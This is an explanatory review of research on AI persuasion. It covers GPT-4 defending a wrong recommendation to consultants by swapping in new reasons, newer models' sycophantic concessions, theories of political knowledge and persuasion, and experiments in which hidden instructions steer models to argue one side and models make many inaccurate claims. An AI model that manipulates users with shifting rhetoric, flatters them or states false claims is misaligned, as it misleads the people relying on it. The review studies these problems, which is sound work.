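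The consultant was right on every factual point, but GPT-4 still recommends A. It has replaced its original reason with new ones. A consultant who asks only whether the latest reply sounds reasonable could easily miss this. It helps to write down the reason for the first recommendation and check whether the corrected facts still support it.

But if B had grown by only 3%, A would still be the fastest-growing brand at 5%, and GPT-4 would be right to apologise, correct the figure and keep its recommendation. Its first reply could be word for word the same in both cases, so sorting replies by their rhetoric can't show whether GPT-4 is defending a good answer or a bad one. To tell, someone has to work out whether the correction changes the conclusion.

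### Why some reports give 244 consultants

Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244, not 72. Both figures are probably right, but for different groups. In the experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 244 consultants worked on the brand case with GPT-4, 119 without training and 125 with it. The 72 would then be the roughly 30% of this group who tried to validate GPT-4's output. This is an inference from the matching firm, model, task and totals.

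The 4,339 prompts probably came from all 244 consultants rather than only 72. If 72 people had written them, each would have written about 60 in a session that averaged less than half an hour, or one every 28 seconds. With 244 people, the average is a more believable 18 each. Members of the research team, writing in Fortune (2026), also counted nearly 5,000 interactions for 244 consultants.

If so, most of the 4,339 prompts were ordinary requests, and the evidence about challenges comes from a much smaller number. Skills4Good AI, a company that sells courses on checking AI output, reports 132 validation attempts, fewer than two per consultant. At that rate, few consultants can have challenged GPT-4 often enough to see all three stages, so the evidence for the later stages probably comes from a small number of conversations.

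Those conversations may also be unrepresentative. A consultant whose objection GPT-4 accepts has no reason to object again, so the longest disputes will be the ones in which it kept defending its answer. This could make GPT-4 appear to concede less often under pressure than it did. Skills4Good AI writes that escalation followed all 132 attempts, which would rule this out, but the company has a product to sell and is a weak source for such a strong claim.

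### Whether questioning changed anyone's mind

Randazzo and colleagues' coding covers what GPT-4 wrote, not what the consultants believed. Steven Randazzo told Walsh that the human ends up persuaded, "or just simply beaten down enough", to accept the output. That may be true of some consultants, but a count of rhetorical tactics can't show how many. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* makes the more careful claim that large amounts of unrequested data "could" lead users to override their own judgement.

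The fall in correct answers also doesn't show whether questioning GPT-4 helped, because the published total is consistent with either possibility. Of the 244 consultants with GPT-4, about 159 (65%) recommended the right brand. If 80% of the 72 who questioned it were right, then 59% of the other 172 were right, and questioning would look helpful. If only half of the 72 were right, then 72% of the others were right, and questioning would look harmful.

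Even the real split between consultants who questioned GPT-4 and those who didn't would be hard to interpret, because they chose for themselves whether to question it. More careful people may have asked more questions and read the interviews more closely. A fair test would randomly assign half the consultants to challenge the model before deciding, then compare their final answers with the other half's.

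A related study of 244 BCG consultants on the same kind of case gives some indirect evidence. As Walsh, in *3 ways to use AI*, reports, the researchers sorted the consultants by how they worked:

- "Cyborgs" (60%) worked with GPT-4 throughout, sometimes taking its advice and sometimes pushing back.
- "Self-automators" (27%) handed over nearly the whole task.
- "Centaurs" (14%) did the analysis themselves and asked GPT-4 narrow questions.

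The centaurs gave the most accurate recommendations. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one who asked the AI how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel. It also warns that GPT-4 could confidently reinforce a wrong approach even when cyborgs checked its answers.

This suggests that what a professional asks matters. A consultant can easily check a growth formula, and asking for one doesn't commit them to any brand. If they ask GPT-4 to defend its choice of brand, they get another argument they have to judge. But there were only about 34 centaurs, and nobody assigned them to work that way. They may have been accurate because they already knew how to solve the case, which would also explain why they needed so little help.

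### Downes's objections

The Canadian education writer Stephen Downes (2026) thought the research used a dated theory of rhetoric and a dated model, and doubted that the case had a correct answer. He pointed out that a business student might also defend an answer against a professor's judgement. He added that language models imitate how people respond when told to validate an answer, as their makers intended.

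His complaint that the rhetorical classification is old is the least damaging, since an old classification can still be useful. A bigger problem is that its categories include good practice. Randazzo and colleagues counted replies that showed their calculations as ethos and replies that compared data as logos, but a careful reviewer would want both. In addition, many of the consultants' challenges were requests for clarification or justification, which call for a longer reply with more reasons whether or not the original answer was right.

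The correct answer is open to doubt because the company was fictitious, so nobody could invest in a brand and see what happened. "Correct" meant the brand that the case's designers had written the evidence to favour. BCG maintains that the case had a clear right answer, and 84.5% of the consultants working without AI chose it. Guessing among three brands would produce far less agreement. The agreement could partly reflect a shared way of thinking, because the consultants all worked for one firm, which uses similar cases to select its staff. But the simplest explanation is that the interviews favoured one brand and most people who read them noticed.

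The case is therefore a reasonable test of whether consultants with GPT-4 overlook evidence they would otherwise use. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 defended falsehoods, because a memo can recommend the wrong brand using only accurate figures, and a reply that repeats those figures is one-sided rather than false.

### Models that concede too readily

Downes is right that a 2023 model may not represent current ones, and newer models may instead be too quick to agree with users. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested whether models change their position over several rounds of persuasion, when the user is right and when the user is wrong. It reports a trend toward sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, in newer models. A*STAR's *AI’s peer pressure problem in persuasion* (2026) also describes leading models giving in to users who persist with misleading arguments. Ferrazzi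 and Smith cite Stanford research in which 11 models endorsed users' actions substantially more often than other people did.

An AI that gives in to every objection might seem safer than one that gives in to none, but a reviewer learns equally little from either. What matters is whether the model responds differently when it is wrong. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the answer is right, after the reply = odds before × P(reply if right) ÷ P(reply if wrong).

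Suppose a model's answers are right 80% of the time, and a reviewer challenges every one of them.

| Model | Concedes when right | Concedes when wrong | Chance the answer is right if it stands firm | Chance the answer is right if it concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 0% | 0% | 80% | never happens |
| Sycophantic | 90% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Selective | 10% | 60% | 90% | 40% |

The sycophantic model does the more obvious damage, because a reviewer who takes its concessions at face value will abandon 90% of its right answers. A reviewer reassured by the stubborn model's firmness will keep all of its wrong answers. Only the selective model's replies help a reviewer tell which answers are right, and even then, four in ten of the answers it gives up were right.

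Randazzo and colleagues' results can't show which row GPT-4 belonged in. The researchers built the case so that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong, so the consultants mostly challenged wrong answers. The comparison also needs GPT-4's replies to mistaken objections to right answers, which are missing.

How readily a model concedes also depends on its instructions. GPT-5, a newer model than the GPT-4 that the consultants used, never conceded when Jones and colleagues told it which answer to argue for. An analyst who questions an AI supplied by a company with an interest in the answer may therefore find that it won't concede, even if the same model would do so easily under other instructions.

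Asking the same question again in different words is also a poor check. A separate Fortune article (2026) described research in which researchers asked seven newer models for strategic advice. In many cases, the models recommended a similar strategy even after the prompt was reworded or asked for pros and cons. A consultant who got the same recommendation three times could take this as confirmation, when it may only be the advice the model gives most businesses. Rewording a prompt is also different from objecting to the answer, so a model that answers reworded prompts consistently could still change its answer as soon as someone disagreed.

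These findings come from different tasks and models, so they don't support a single description of how current AI responds to a challenge. An organisation that wants to rely on questioning would have to test its own model on its own kind of problem and measure how often the model concedes when it is right and when it is wrong.

### Financial, legal and intelligence analysts

Very few experiments have tested working financial, legal or intelligence analysts who receive a wrong AI analysis and can question it. Logg and colleagues studied national security professionals, but gave them numerical advice with no argument to examine. In the personal finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, the AI was never wrong. In its course marketing, Skills4Good AI describes a fictional commercial litigator whose chatbot defends a misread precedent by citing three more authorities.

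Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite two studies of AI assistance in related fields, with different results on who is most at risk. Choi and Schwarcz (2024) found that AI greatly helped the weakest students on law school exams but made the strongest ones do worse. Otis and colleagues (2024) found that high performers among small-scale entrepreneurs in Kenya gained from AI advice, while low performers tended to do worse when they followed it. The strong law students may have had more to lose by deferring to the AI, while the strong entrepreneurs may have been better at choosing which advice to use. Neither result isolates how people responded to wrong advice.

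The BCG results may not carry over to these professions, because the value of questioning an AI depends partly on what the user can check its replies against. The consultants had all the relevant evidence in one spreadsheet and a set of interviews. A lawyer can usually open the judgment a chatbot cites, as the fictional litigator does when she finds that her precedent covers only consumer contracts. An intelligence analyst assessing a foreign government's intentions may have no document that settles the question, and would then have to rely much more on how convincing the replies seem.

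## Theories of how education and political knowledge affect persuasion

People who discuss immigration or taxes with a chatbot usually have only their schooling and political knowledge to help them judge its arguments, whereas an analyst who doubts a chatbot's figures can sometimes check them against a spreadsheet. Political psychologists were studying who is persuaded long before chatbots existed, and they have competing theories about whether educated and well-informed people should be harder to persuade than others.

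### Receiving a message and accepting it

In the 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire divided persuasion into two steps. A person has to receive a message, which means noticing and understanding it, and then accept it. Knowledge should affect these steps in opposite directions, because well-informed people come across more messages but also know more reasons to reject them.

Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), built a theory of public opinion around this. *The RAS Model*, which tests the theory on the 1988 Canadian election, explains that reception depends mainly on how closely a person follows politics. Acceptance depends on whether the message fits the person's political leanings. According to the axioms in *Zaller's RAS Model*, people tend to resist arguments that conflict with their leanings only if they know enough to see the conflict.

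Suppose a government campaigns for a new tax among people inclined to oppose it. The rates below are invented, and multiplying the reception rate by the acceptance rate gives the chance that the campaign changes a person's mind.

| Political knowledge | Receives the message | Accepts it once received | Changes their mind | Changes their mind if everyone receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
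| Moderate | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

The campaign persuades moderately informed people most. Reception doubles from low to moderate knowledge, while acceptance falls by only a quarter, so persuasion rises by half. From moderate to high knowledge, reception rises by half but acceptance halves, so persuasion falls by a quarter.

If an experimenter requires everyone to discuss the tax with a chatbot, reception is close to 1. Persuasion then depends only on acceptance, so it falls steadily with knowledge, as the last column shows. The campaign hardly persuaded the least informed people because most of them never noticed it, but in the experiment they are the easiest to persuade.

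Reception would not be exactly 1, because some people will skim the conversation or fail to follow it. But persuasion would still fall as knowledge rises if reception rates were 0.8, 0.95 and 1 from the least to the most knowledgeable group, since persuasion would then be 0.64, 0.57 and 0.30. A chatbot can also rephrase whatever a person doesn't understand, so poor comprehension should limit persuasion less than it would with a leaflet.

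The model is hard to test with surveys alone because it can fit almost any pattern. For example, if an obscure message reached the least, moderately and best-informed people at rates of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.7, persuasion rates would be 0.04, 0.12 and 0.21, so the best-informed people would be persuaded most often. A required conversation is a better test because it rules out most of these possible patterns.

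The predicted fall also applies only where political knowledge helps people recognise that an argument conflicts with their leanings. If a chatbot argues about which kind of filter a reservoir needs, and no party has taken a side, knowing political facts such as how many votes override a veto gives people no reason to resist. Zaller later wrote in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* that the model remains sound but that the book had given too little weight to opinions that political elites can't easily shape. If poorly informed people hold such opinions too, an acceptance rate of 0.8 may be too high for them on issues they care about, and the fall would be less steep.

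### The sophistication effect

In Zaller's model, knowledge lets people recognise arguments that oppose their views. It may also help them rebut those arguments. Motivated reasoning is reasoning toward a conclusion the person already wants to reach. The sophistication effect is the finding that politically knowledgeable people defend their existing views more skilfully against contrary evidence, though researchers disagree about the extent of the effect.

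Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, tested for it in two experiments with 126 and 136 students on introductory politics courses. The students first reported their attitudes to gun control or affirmative action. They then chose eight of 16 hidden arguments to read, each labelled with its source, such as the National Rifle Association, and reported their attitudes again. On the other issue, they rated the strength of four arguments for and four against. A 17-question quiz measured their political knowledge. The researchers told the students to be even-handed and to expect to explain the controversy to other students.

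The most knowledgeable third of students chose arguments from their own side 70% to 75% of the time and generally rated arguments they agreed with as stronger. The least knowledgeable third mostly showed little bias in their ratings, though on gun control in the first experiment they were as biased as the most knowledgeable.

The computer secretly timed how long students spent on each argument. Knowledgeable students and those with strong opinions spent roughly 25% to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with. In the second experiment, students wrote down their thoughts about four of the arguments. They wrote more thoughts about arguments they disagreed with, and nearly all of these were criticisms. Knowledgeable students wrote more in total and were more one-sided, which suggests they spent at least some of the extra time looking for faults.

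Taber and Lodge tested whether this made attitudes more extreme by fitting a line that predicted each student's later attitude from the earlier one, both measured from 0 to 1. A slope above 1 means that supporters and opponents moved further apart.

| Task | Slope, least knowledgeable third | Slope, most knowledgeable third |
|---|---|---|
| Rating arguments on affirmative action | 1.20 | 1.27 |
| Choosing arguments on affirmative action | 0.93 | 1.33 |
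| Rating arguments on gun control | 0.76 | 1.15 |
| Choosing arguments on gun control | 1.04 | 1.22 |

Given the slope of 1.27 and its constant, a knowledgeable student who started at 0.80 would finish at about 0.87 after reading the eight arguments, and one who started at 0.30 would finish at about 0.23 after reading the same arguments.

The evidence for polarisation is weaker than the evidence for biased ratings. Both gun control slopes for knowledgeable students are statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. When students rated arguments on affirmative action, the least knowledgeable third polarised almost as much as the knowledgeable students. Every student read arguments, so there is also no comparison group for measuring how far attitudes would have drifted just from answering the same questions twice.

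If the effect is real, it protects false beliefs as well as true ones. Suppose two well-read people disagree about whether rent control reduces the housing supply. Any study covers particular cities over a limited period and leaves something out. The person who is wrong can point to these limits as easily as the person who is right, and the more either of them knows about research methods, the more faults they will find in studies they dislike. Someone who knows less might be unable to rebut a good study and so accept it.

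### Numerical skill and party loyalty

Surveys show a similar pattern for general education. Better-educated Democrats and Republicans disagree more than less-educated ones about factual questions such as the causes of climate change. Zaller's model could produce this pattern even if better-educated people had no skill at rebuttal. If everyone in the earlier example accepted 90% of the messages they received from their own side, the best-informed people would accept 81% of all their own side's messages and 27% of the other side's. The least informed would accept 27% and 24%, so they would have much less reason to disagree along party lines.

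Surveys therefore can't show whether skilled people reason in a more partisan way. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tried to test this directly by giving 1,111 American adults a table of results to interpret. The table showed some participants whether rashes got better or worse with and without a new skin cream, and showed others whether crime rose or fell in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also tested participants' numeracy, their ability and inclination to reason with numbers.

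In the version of the puzzle that *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* describes, crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75. It rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Crime therefore rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without, so the data support gun control. Many people instead notice that 223 is the biggest number and wrongly conclude that gun control increases crime.

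Among the most numerate tenth of participants, 75% got the answer right in the skin cream version but only 57% did in the gun version. The estimates below are for the gun version. They show how much more often a person who answered seven of the nine numeracy questions correctly read the data correctly than a person who answered three.

| | When the right answer suited their politics | When it contradicted their politics |
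|---|---|---|
| Conservative Republicans | 21 points | 3 points |
| Liberal Democrats | 32 points | 11 points |

Kahan and colleagues proposed that numerate people stopped at the intuitive but wrong answer if they liked it, and worked through the ratios if they didn't. Numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited them, compared with 25 points for less numerate partisans.

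On these figures, numeracy made people more divided but not less accurate. Numerate partisans did at least as well as less numerate ones even when the right answer was unwelcome, although the margins of error are wide, at 16 to 20 points. But numeracy did not help people correct mistakes that suited their politics, so numerate people could not be relied on to catch false claims that favored their own side.

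Kahan and colleagues also explain why intelligent people might reason like this. One person's opinion on climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but they can lose friends and standing if their group rejects that opinion. This applies only to facts on which people's views signal group loyalty. The researchers note that such facts are rare, and that Americans don't divide along party lines over whether antibiotics work on bacterial infections, for example. So this theory gives no reason to expect skill to backfire on most of the questions people ask a chatbot.

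The result has not replicated well. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) repeated the test with 2,355 Americans and five political issues, using the numbers from the original study. One of the original researchers agreed beforehand that the sample was representative enough. Numeracy improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited a participant's politics. On gun control, the original topic, the partisan gap was clear only among the less numerate half. The paper lists one earlier replication that succeeded, six that failed and three with mixed results. One of the failures, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans in any of its scenarios.

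People in the larger study were still 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. Kahan and colleagues' further finding, that skilled reasoners are more partisan, is disputed, and the better evidence is now against it, at least for reading a table of data.

### How prior beliefs can look like bias

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, object to a class of experiments on motivated reasoning. When researchers reverse a study's result so that it conflicts with a person's politics, the new result usually also conflicts with what the person already believes about the facts. The person may then doubt the result because it is surprising, rather than to protect a political identity.

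For example, suppose a reader is 90% sure that a policy works and thinks any given study has an 80% chance of being sound. The reader also assumes that sound studies always report the truth and that unsound ones are equally likely to report either result.

If a study reports that the policy works, the probability that it is sound is

(0.9 × 0.8) ÷ (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.72 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 88%.

If the same study reports that the policy fails, the probability is

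(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.08 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 44%.

A reader with no opinion about the policy would put both at 80%. The reader with the strong opinion looks biased but is only applying probability theory to an existing belief. Politically knowledgeable people tend to have more definite beliefs about the facts, so they could seem more biased than others even if they reasoned perfectly.

An argument can persuade readers even if they rate it poorly. In the calculation, the unwelcome report lowers the reader's confidence in the policy from 90% to 50%, even though the reader thinks the study is probably unsound. Kunda (1987) observed something similar among women who drank a lot of coffee. They were more critical than other people of research linking coffee to a disease in women, but still substantially raised their estimates of their own risk.

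But prior beliefs can't explain all the experimental results. If this reader saw one study on each side, the two would cancel out and the reader would stay at 90%. The polarisation that Taber and Lodge reported after balanced arguments therefore needs another explanation, such as different levels of trust in the two sides' sources, or motivated reasoning. When Stagnaro and colleagues allowed for people's prior beliefs about the policy, the partisan gap in reading the table shrank only from 9.3 to 8.1 points.

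In *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), the same team measured how people change their beliefs. In the first of its two studies, 501 Americans rated the probability that each of 16 political statements was true. After each rating, they saw a signal, "TRUE" or "FALSE", that they knew would be correct two thirds of the time, and they later rated the statements again. Someone who starts at 60% and sees "TRUE" should move to 75%. People who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking finished closer to the correct figures on average. Low scorers reacted too little to welcome signals and too much to unwelcome ones. High scorers moved more after welcome signals and less after unwelcome ones, which looks like the sophistication effect, but both differences brought them closer to the correct figures.

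This is good evidence that analytic people don't generally distort information to suit their party. It is weaker evidence against the sophistication effect, because a skilled arguer has nothing to rebut in a single word. Analytic thinking also differs from political knowledge, since someone can be good at logic puzzles without knowing any arguments about guns.

### Backlash and parallel persuasion

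The most worrying version of the sophistication effect is backlash, in which evidence against an opinion strengthens it. If this happens, a truthful AI could make well-informed people who hold a false belief even surer of it. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) reports three large survey experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, that found no backlash even in the conditions where theory made it most likely. *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)* confirms that in all three experiments, people's opinions moved in the direction of the information they received.

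In his book *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock argues more broadly, from original experiments, replications and reanalyses, that different groups respond to the same information by moving in the same direction by similar amounts, even when they are on opposite sides of an issue. If supporters of a higher minimum wage start at 80 on a 100-point scale and opponents at 30, an argument for raising it might move them to 83 and 33. The groups would still be 50 points apart, even though the argument had persuaded both equally.

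If this holds for knowledge and schooling as well, an AI's argument should move educated people about as much as everyone else. Strong disagreement after an argument would also be poor evidence of resistance, since the opponents at 33 moved but still reject the policy.

Even when an argument causes no backlash, some people may resist it by moving less than others, such as one point instead of three. Survey experiments can easily miss such differences because their average effects are often small. If an argument moves people by three points on average, and the better-educated half moves one point less than the other half, detecting that difference as reliably as the average effect would take about 36 times as many participants. The difference is a third of the size of the average effect, which multiplies the required sample by nine, and comparing two halves doubles the standard error, which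 multiplies the required sample by another four.

The theories therefore make different predictions for someone who has to hear out an AI arguing against their opinion:

| Theory | How more knowledge should affect the change in opinion |
|---|---|
| Reception and acceptance | Smaller change, if the person can see that the argument conflicts with their leanings |
| Sophistication effect | Smaller change, or movement the other way |
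| Unbiased reasoning from prior beliefs | Smaller change, if knowledge has made the person surer |
| Parallel persuasion | About the same change |

If knowledgeable people changed their views less, that would count against parallel persuasion, but it wouldn't show which of the other explanations was right. Researchers would also need to measure how sure people were beforehand and what objections they thought of.

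### Resisting a message and judging it correctly

All four predictions are about how far people's views move, whether or not the AI's argument is true. Suppose a well-informed partisan accepts 30% of arguments against their side and 90% of arguments for it, true or false. A less informed person, who often can't tell which side an argument helps, accepts 60% of both. If an AI argues against each person's existing view, as in many persuasion experiments, the partisan accepts half as many arguments and so looks more resistant. If it makes false arguments that favor each person's side, the partisan accepts 50% more of them than the less informed person does. If true and false arguments are each split evenly between the two sides, both people accept 60% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones, so neither resists false arguments more than true ones.

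An experiment in which the AI only argues against participants' opinions would therefore miss the main weakness of informed partisans. The experiment would also need to include false arguments that they would like to believe.

General education might help people judge arguments without making them harder to persuade. Someone who has learned to read a table of data should find good statistics more convincing and bad ones less so. The results of Stagnaro and colleagues are consistent with this, since numeracy helped people reach the right answer even when they disliked that answer. Pennycook et al., in *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States*, also found that people who did better on tests of reasoning held fewer false beliefs about the disease regardless of party, though there was some evidence that such people were more politically divided in the United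 States.

But the table in these experiments contained all the information needed to find the right answer, and an AI's argument may not. An AI arguing against gun control could truthfully report that crime rose in 223 of the 298 cities with gun control and leave out the cities without it. A well-educated reader might notice the missing comparison and refuse to draw a conclusion. To know that the AI's conclusion is wrong, the reader would also need to know that crime rose in 107 of the 128 cities without gun control, which general schooling wouldn't teach them.

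## What experiments show about educated and informed people facing AI persuasion

To choose between these theories, researchers can have an AI argue with many people and check whether it persuades the better-educated or better-informed ones less. The largest experiments on AI persuasion recorded participants' education and their political interest or knowledge, but few report this comparison. Those that do found no clear sign that being educated or informed protects people, though they were too small to rule out substantial protection.

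### Political interest and news habits

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) planned one of the most direct tests in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. Each of 1,523 Americans considered one proposal on each of four topics: gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For most proposals, the participant first had a three-minute conversation with an AI. Some of the models had hidden instructions to argue the conservative or the liberal side. Others had leaned one way on that topic in earlier tests, but were instructed only to stay on the subject and behave naturally. Participants then said whether they supported or opposed the proposal.

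When hidden instructions steered the AI to the conservative side, participants' odds of giving the conservative answer were about 3.3 times as high as when the instructions steered it to the liberal side. For the unsteered models, this odds ratio was 0.98, which means they had no detectable effect.

Before collecting these data, Aldahoul and colleagues registered six possible moderators, which are variables that might change the size of the effect. They tested each one in all advocacy conversations together, and separately in the unsteered and steered ones. The first five rows below give the factor by which the odds ratio changes for each standard deviation above the average participant, so a figure below 1 means less persuasion. The last row compares arguments against the participant's own party with other arguments. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

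| Moderator | All | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political interest | 1.04 (0.89–1.21) | 1.23 (1.01–1.49) | 0.76 (0.58–1.00) |
| Breadth of news sources | 1.01 (0.87–1.16) | 1.08 (0.90–1.29) | 0.89 (0.69–1.15) |
| Familiarity with language models | 0.99 (0.83–1.18) | 0.99 (0.79–1.24) | 0.94 (0.69–1.27) |
| Trust in language models | 1.04 (0.90–1.20) | 0.97 (0.81–1.17) | 1.20 (0.93–1.55) |
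| Seeing language models as neutral | 0.96 (0.83–1.11) | 0.83 (0.69–0.99) | 1.26 (0.98–1.63) |
| AI argued against own party | 0.51 (0.31–0.83) | 0.55 (0.31–0.97) | 0.48 (0.24–0.92) |

Aldahoul and colleagues ran 18 tests, enough that about one should come out significant by chance. They therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence when researchers test several hypotheses together. The only result still significant was that, across all conversations, people moved less when the AI argued against their own party. The researchers had not predicted this difference, and their pilot results had pointed the other way, so they want to see it replicated before anyone relies on it.

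The steered column is the better test of whether political interest makes a difference. The first column mixes steered conversations with unsteered ones, and the researchers deliberately ran more of the unsteered kind. Those conversations did not persuade people on average, so an interested person had little to resist. The first column's estimate is therefore weak evidence that interest makes no difference, even though it is close to 1 and its interval is fairly narrow.

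In the steered conversations, the estimate for political interest is 0.76. Taken at face value, this implies an odds ratio of about 4.3 for people one standard deviation below average interest and 2.5 for people one standard deviation above. The gap would be wider at the lower end of the interval, with odds ratios of 5.7 and 1.9, and would disappear at the upper end.

Aldahoul and colleagues treat this estimate as noise, partly because political interest seemed to have the opposite effect in the unsteered conversations. That is reasonable, and the estimate does not establish that interested people resist AI. The researchers also conclude that persuasion is not confined to politically unsophisticated people. The data support this, since even an odds ratio of 1.9 is a sizeable effect, but they do not show that interested and uninterested people are equally easy to persuade.

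The experiment also measured political interest without testing political knowledge, and someone can follow politics avidly but remember few facts about it. In 391 of the conversations, the participant never wrote anything, and the main analysis included these. If uninterested people were more likely to write nothing during the three minutes, they would seem harder to persuade than they are, because more of them would not have properly received the message.

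The result for party suggests another reason why knowledge might have seemed to have no effect. If informed partisans accept more of their own side's arguments and fewer of the other side's, the two differences could cancel out. None of the six registered tests could detect this, because none tested whether political interest matters more when the AI argues against the person's party.

### Education as a control variable

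Aldahoul and colleagues recorded education too, but used it only as a control variable. The difference is easiest to see in a simplified version of their model:

log-odds of a conservative answer = a + b × (side the AI argues) + c × education.

Here b measures persuasion, and c measures whether educated people give more or fewer conservative answers whatever the AI argues. The model has the same b for everyone. To find out whether education protects people, researchers have to add a term:

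log-odds of a conservative answer = a + b × (side the AI argues) + c × education + d × (side the AI argues) × education.

The extra term, d, is called an interaction. If it is negative, the AI persuades educated people less. A paper that "controls for education" has usually estimated c but not d, so it provides no evidence about whether education protects people.

### Causal forests in Canada and Poland

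Researchers can also use an algorithm to find the people whom an AI persuades most. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had AI models argue for one of two candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. With the standard instructions, the gap in final ratings between people whose AI supported one candidate and people whose AI supported the other was 2.9 points in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland.

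For Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues then used causal forests to look for differences in how much the AI affected different people. They ran this analysis after seeing the main results and label it exploratory. A causal forest consists of many decision trees. Each tree splits a random part of the sample in two, for example into people over and under 50, using the split that makes the AI's effect differ most between the two groups. It then splits each group again in the same way. Averaging the trees' estimates predicts the effect for a person with any combination of characteristics.

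The researchers scored each characteristic by counting how often the forest split on it, weighting each split by how early it came in the tree. They called a characteristic important if its score was above the average for all characteristics. They then predicted the effect for people outside the training data, changing one characteristic at a time and holding the others at their medians.

The Canadian forest had 19 candidate variables and the Polish one had 18. Both sets included education, political interest, political involvement, everyday use of AI and trust in AI. Trust in AI came first in Canada, where the AI moved people more if they generally trusted AI. Age came first in Poland, where the AI moved older people less. Neither education nor political interest came first in either country.

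This is weak evidence against a protective effect of education. An importance score only ranks variables, and one of them will come first even if every difference between people is due to chance. The ranking also favours variables with many possible cut-off points, and age has dozens, while education usually has a handful of levels. The forest also divides its splits among variables that measure similar things. Education tends to correlate with income and political interest, so each of the three may score low even if together they matter a great deal.

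The samples were also not large for this kind of search. The Canadian forest covered only the 766 people who talked to an AI with the standard instructions, and the researchers had to hold some of them back for testing. Aldahoul and colleagues' estimate for steered conversations points the same way (1.20), which gives some support to the result on trust in AI, though its interval is also consistent with no effect.

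If trust in AI does matter, people who distrust it probably discount its arguments whether they are right or wrong. The models in the Canadian study argued for either candidate, and a person who distrusts AI has the same reason to ignore both. Trust is also different from knowledge, since people may distrust chatbots because they have caught them making mistakes or because they have never used one.

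Lin and colleagues' data on voting suggest that comparing educated people with others could mislead if one group was already more certain to vote. They asked people how likely they were to vote, from 0 to 100. Among Trump supporters who started below 100, those who talked to a pro-Trump AI finished 4.0 points higher than those who talked to a pro-Harris one. Among Trump supporters who started at 100, the difference was 0.8 points. Among Harris supporters, the corresponding advantages of the pro-Harris AI were 5.2 and 0.5 points.

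People already at 100, the top of the scale, seemed to resist encouragement only because their scores could not rise. Better-educated Americans vote more often, so more of them will start at 100. A study that compared more and less educated people without allowing for this could easily report that education protects people from AI persuasion. Studies of opinions have the same problem if informed people hold more extreme ones.

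### The largest dataset

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 participants in Britain. They had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues, and measured participants' agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. They also asked participants about their education and political knowledge, but their supplement has no section on how persuasion varied with either.

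Because their participants were not representative of the British population, Hackenburg and colleagues repeated their analysis of model size with the sample weighted to match the census by age, sex and education. The results were practically the same. This might suggest that educated people respond like everyone else, because otherwise changing their share of the sample should change the average.

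Weighting the sample to match the population would not change the average by much, though. Suppose an AI moves graduates by 8 points and other people by 11, and that graduates make up 60% of the sample but 35% of the population. The average effect is 9.2 points in the sample and about 10.0 after weighting. A reader would probably call those averages practically the same, even though the AI moved graduates over a quarter less than other people.

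The results on personalisation may also be relevant. In two of the experiments, some of the models, or the software that chose among their draft replies, received information about the participant, including education and political knowledge. Across all three experiments, personalising the conversation added an average of only 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, which was 8.5 points without it. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as support for theories that people differ little in how they respond to different messages.

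But their conclusion is about which message works on whom, and the small benefit of personalisation is compatible with large differences in overall resistance. Suppose every argument moved educated people half as far as it moved others. The same argument would still work best on both a school-leaver and a professor, so an AI that knew who it was talking to would gain nothing by changing its approach.

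These experiments also show how hard it would be for a knowledgeable person to check what an AI says. The researchers used a search-enabled language model to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. In the conditions they predicted would be most persuasive, the models made an average of 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them, or almost seven, were inaccurate. In a typical condition, models made 5.6 claims per conversation, about one of them false. Conversations across the experiments lasted about nine minutes on average.

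General education can hardly give people the facts they need to catch seven false claims on a randomly chosen issue. It could make them suspicious of a long run of statistics, but that suspicion would apply equally to the 16 or so accurate claims. One could test whether politically knowledgeable people changed their views less when more of the claims were false. In one condition, the researchers instructed a model to use fabricated information, but this raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so even very perceptive participants would have had few additional false claims to react to.

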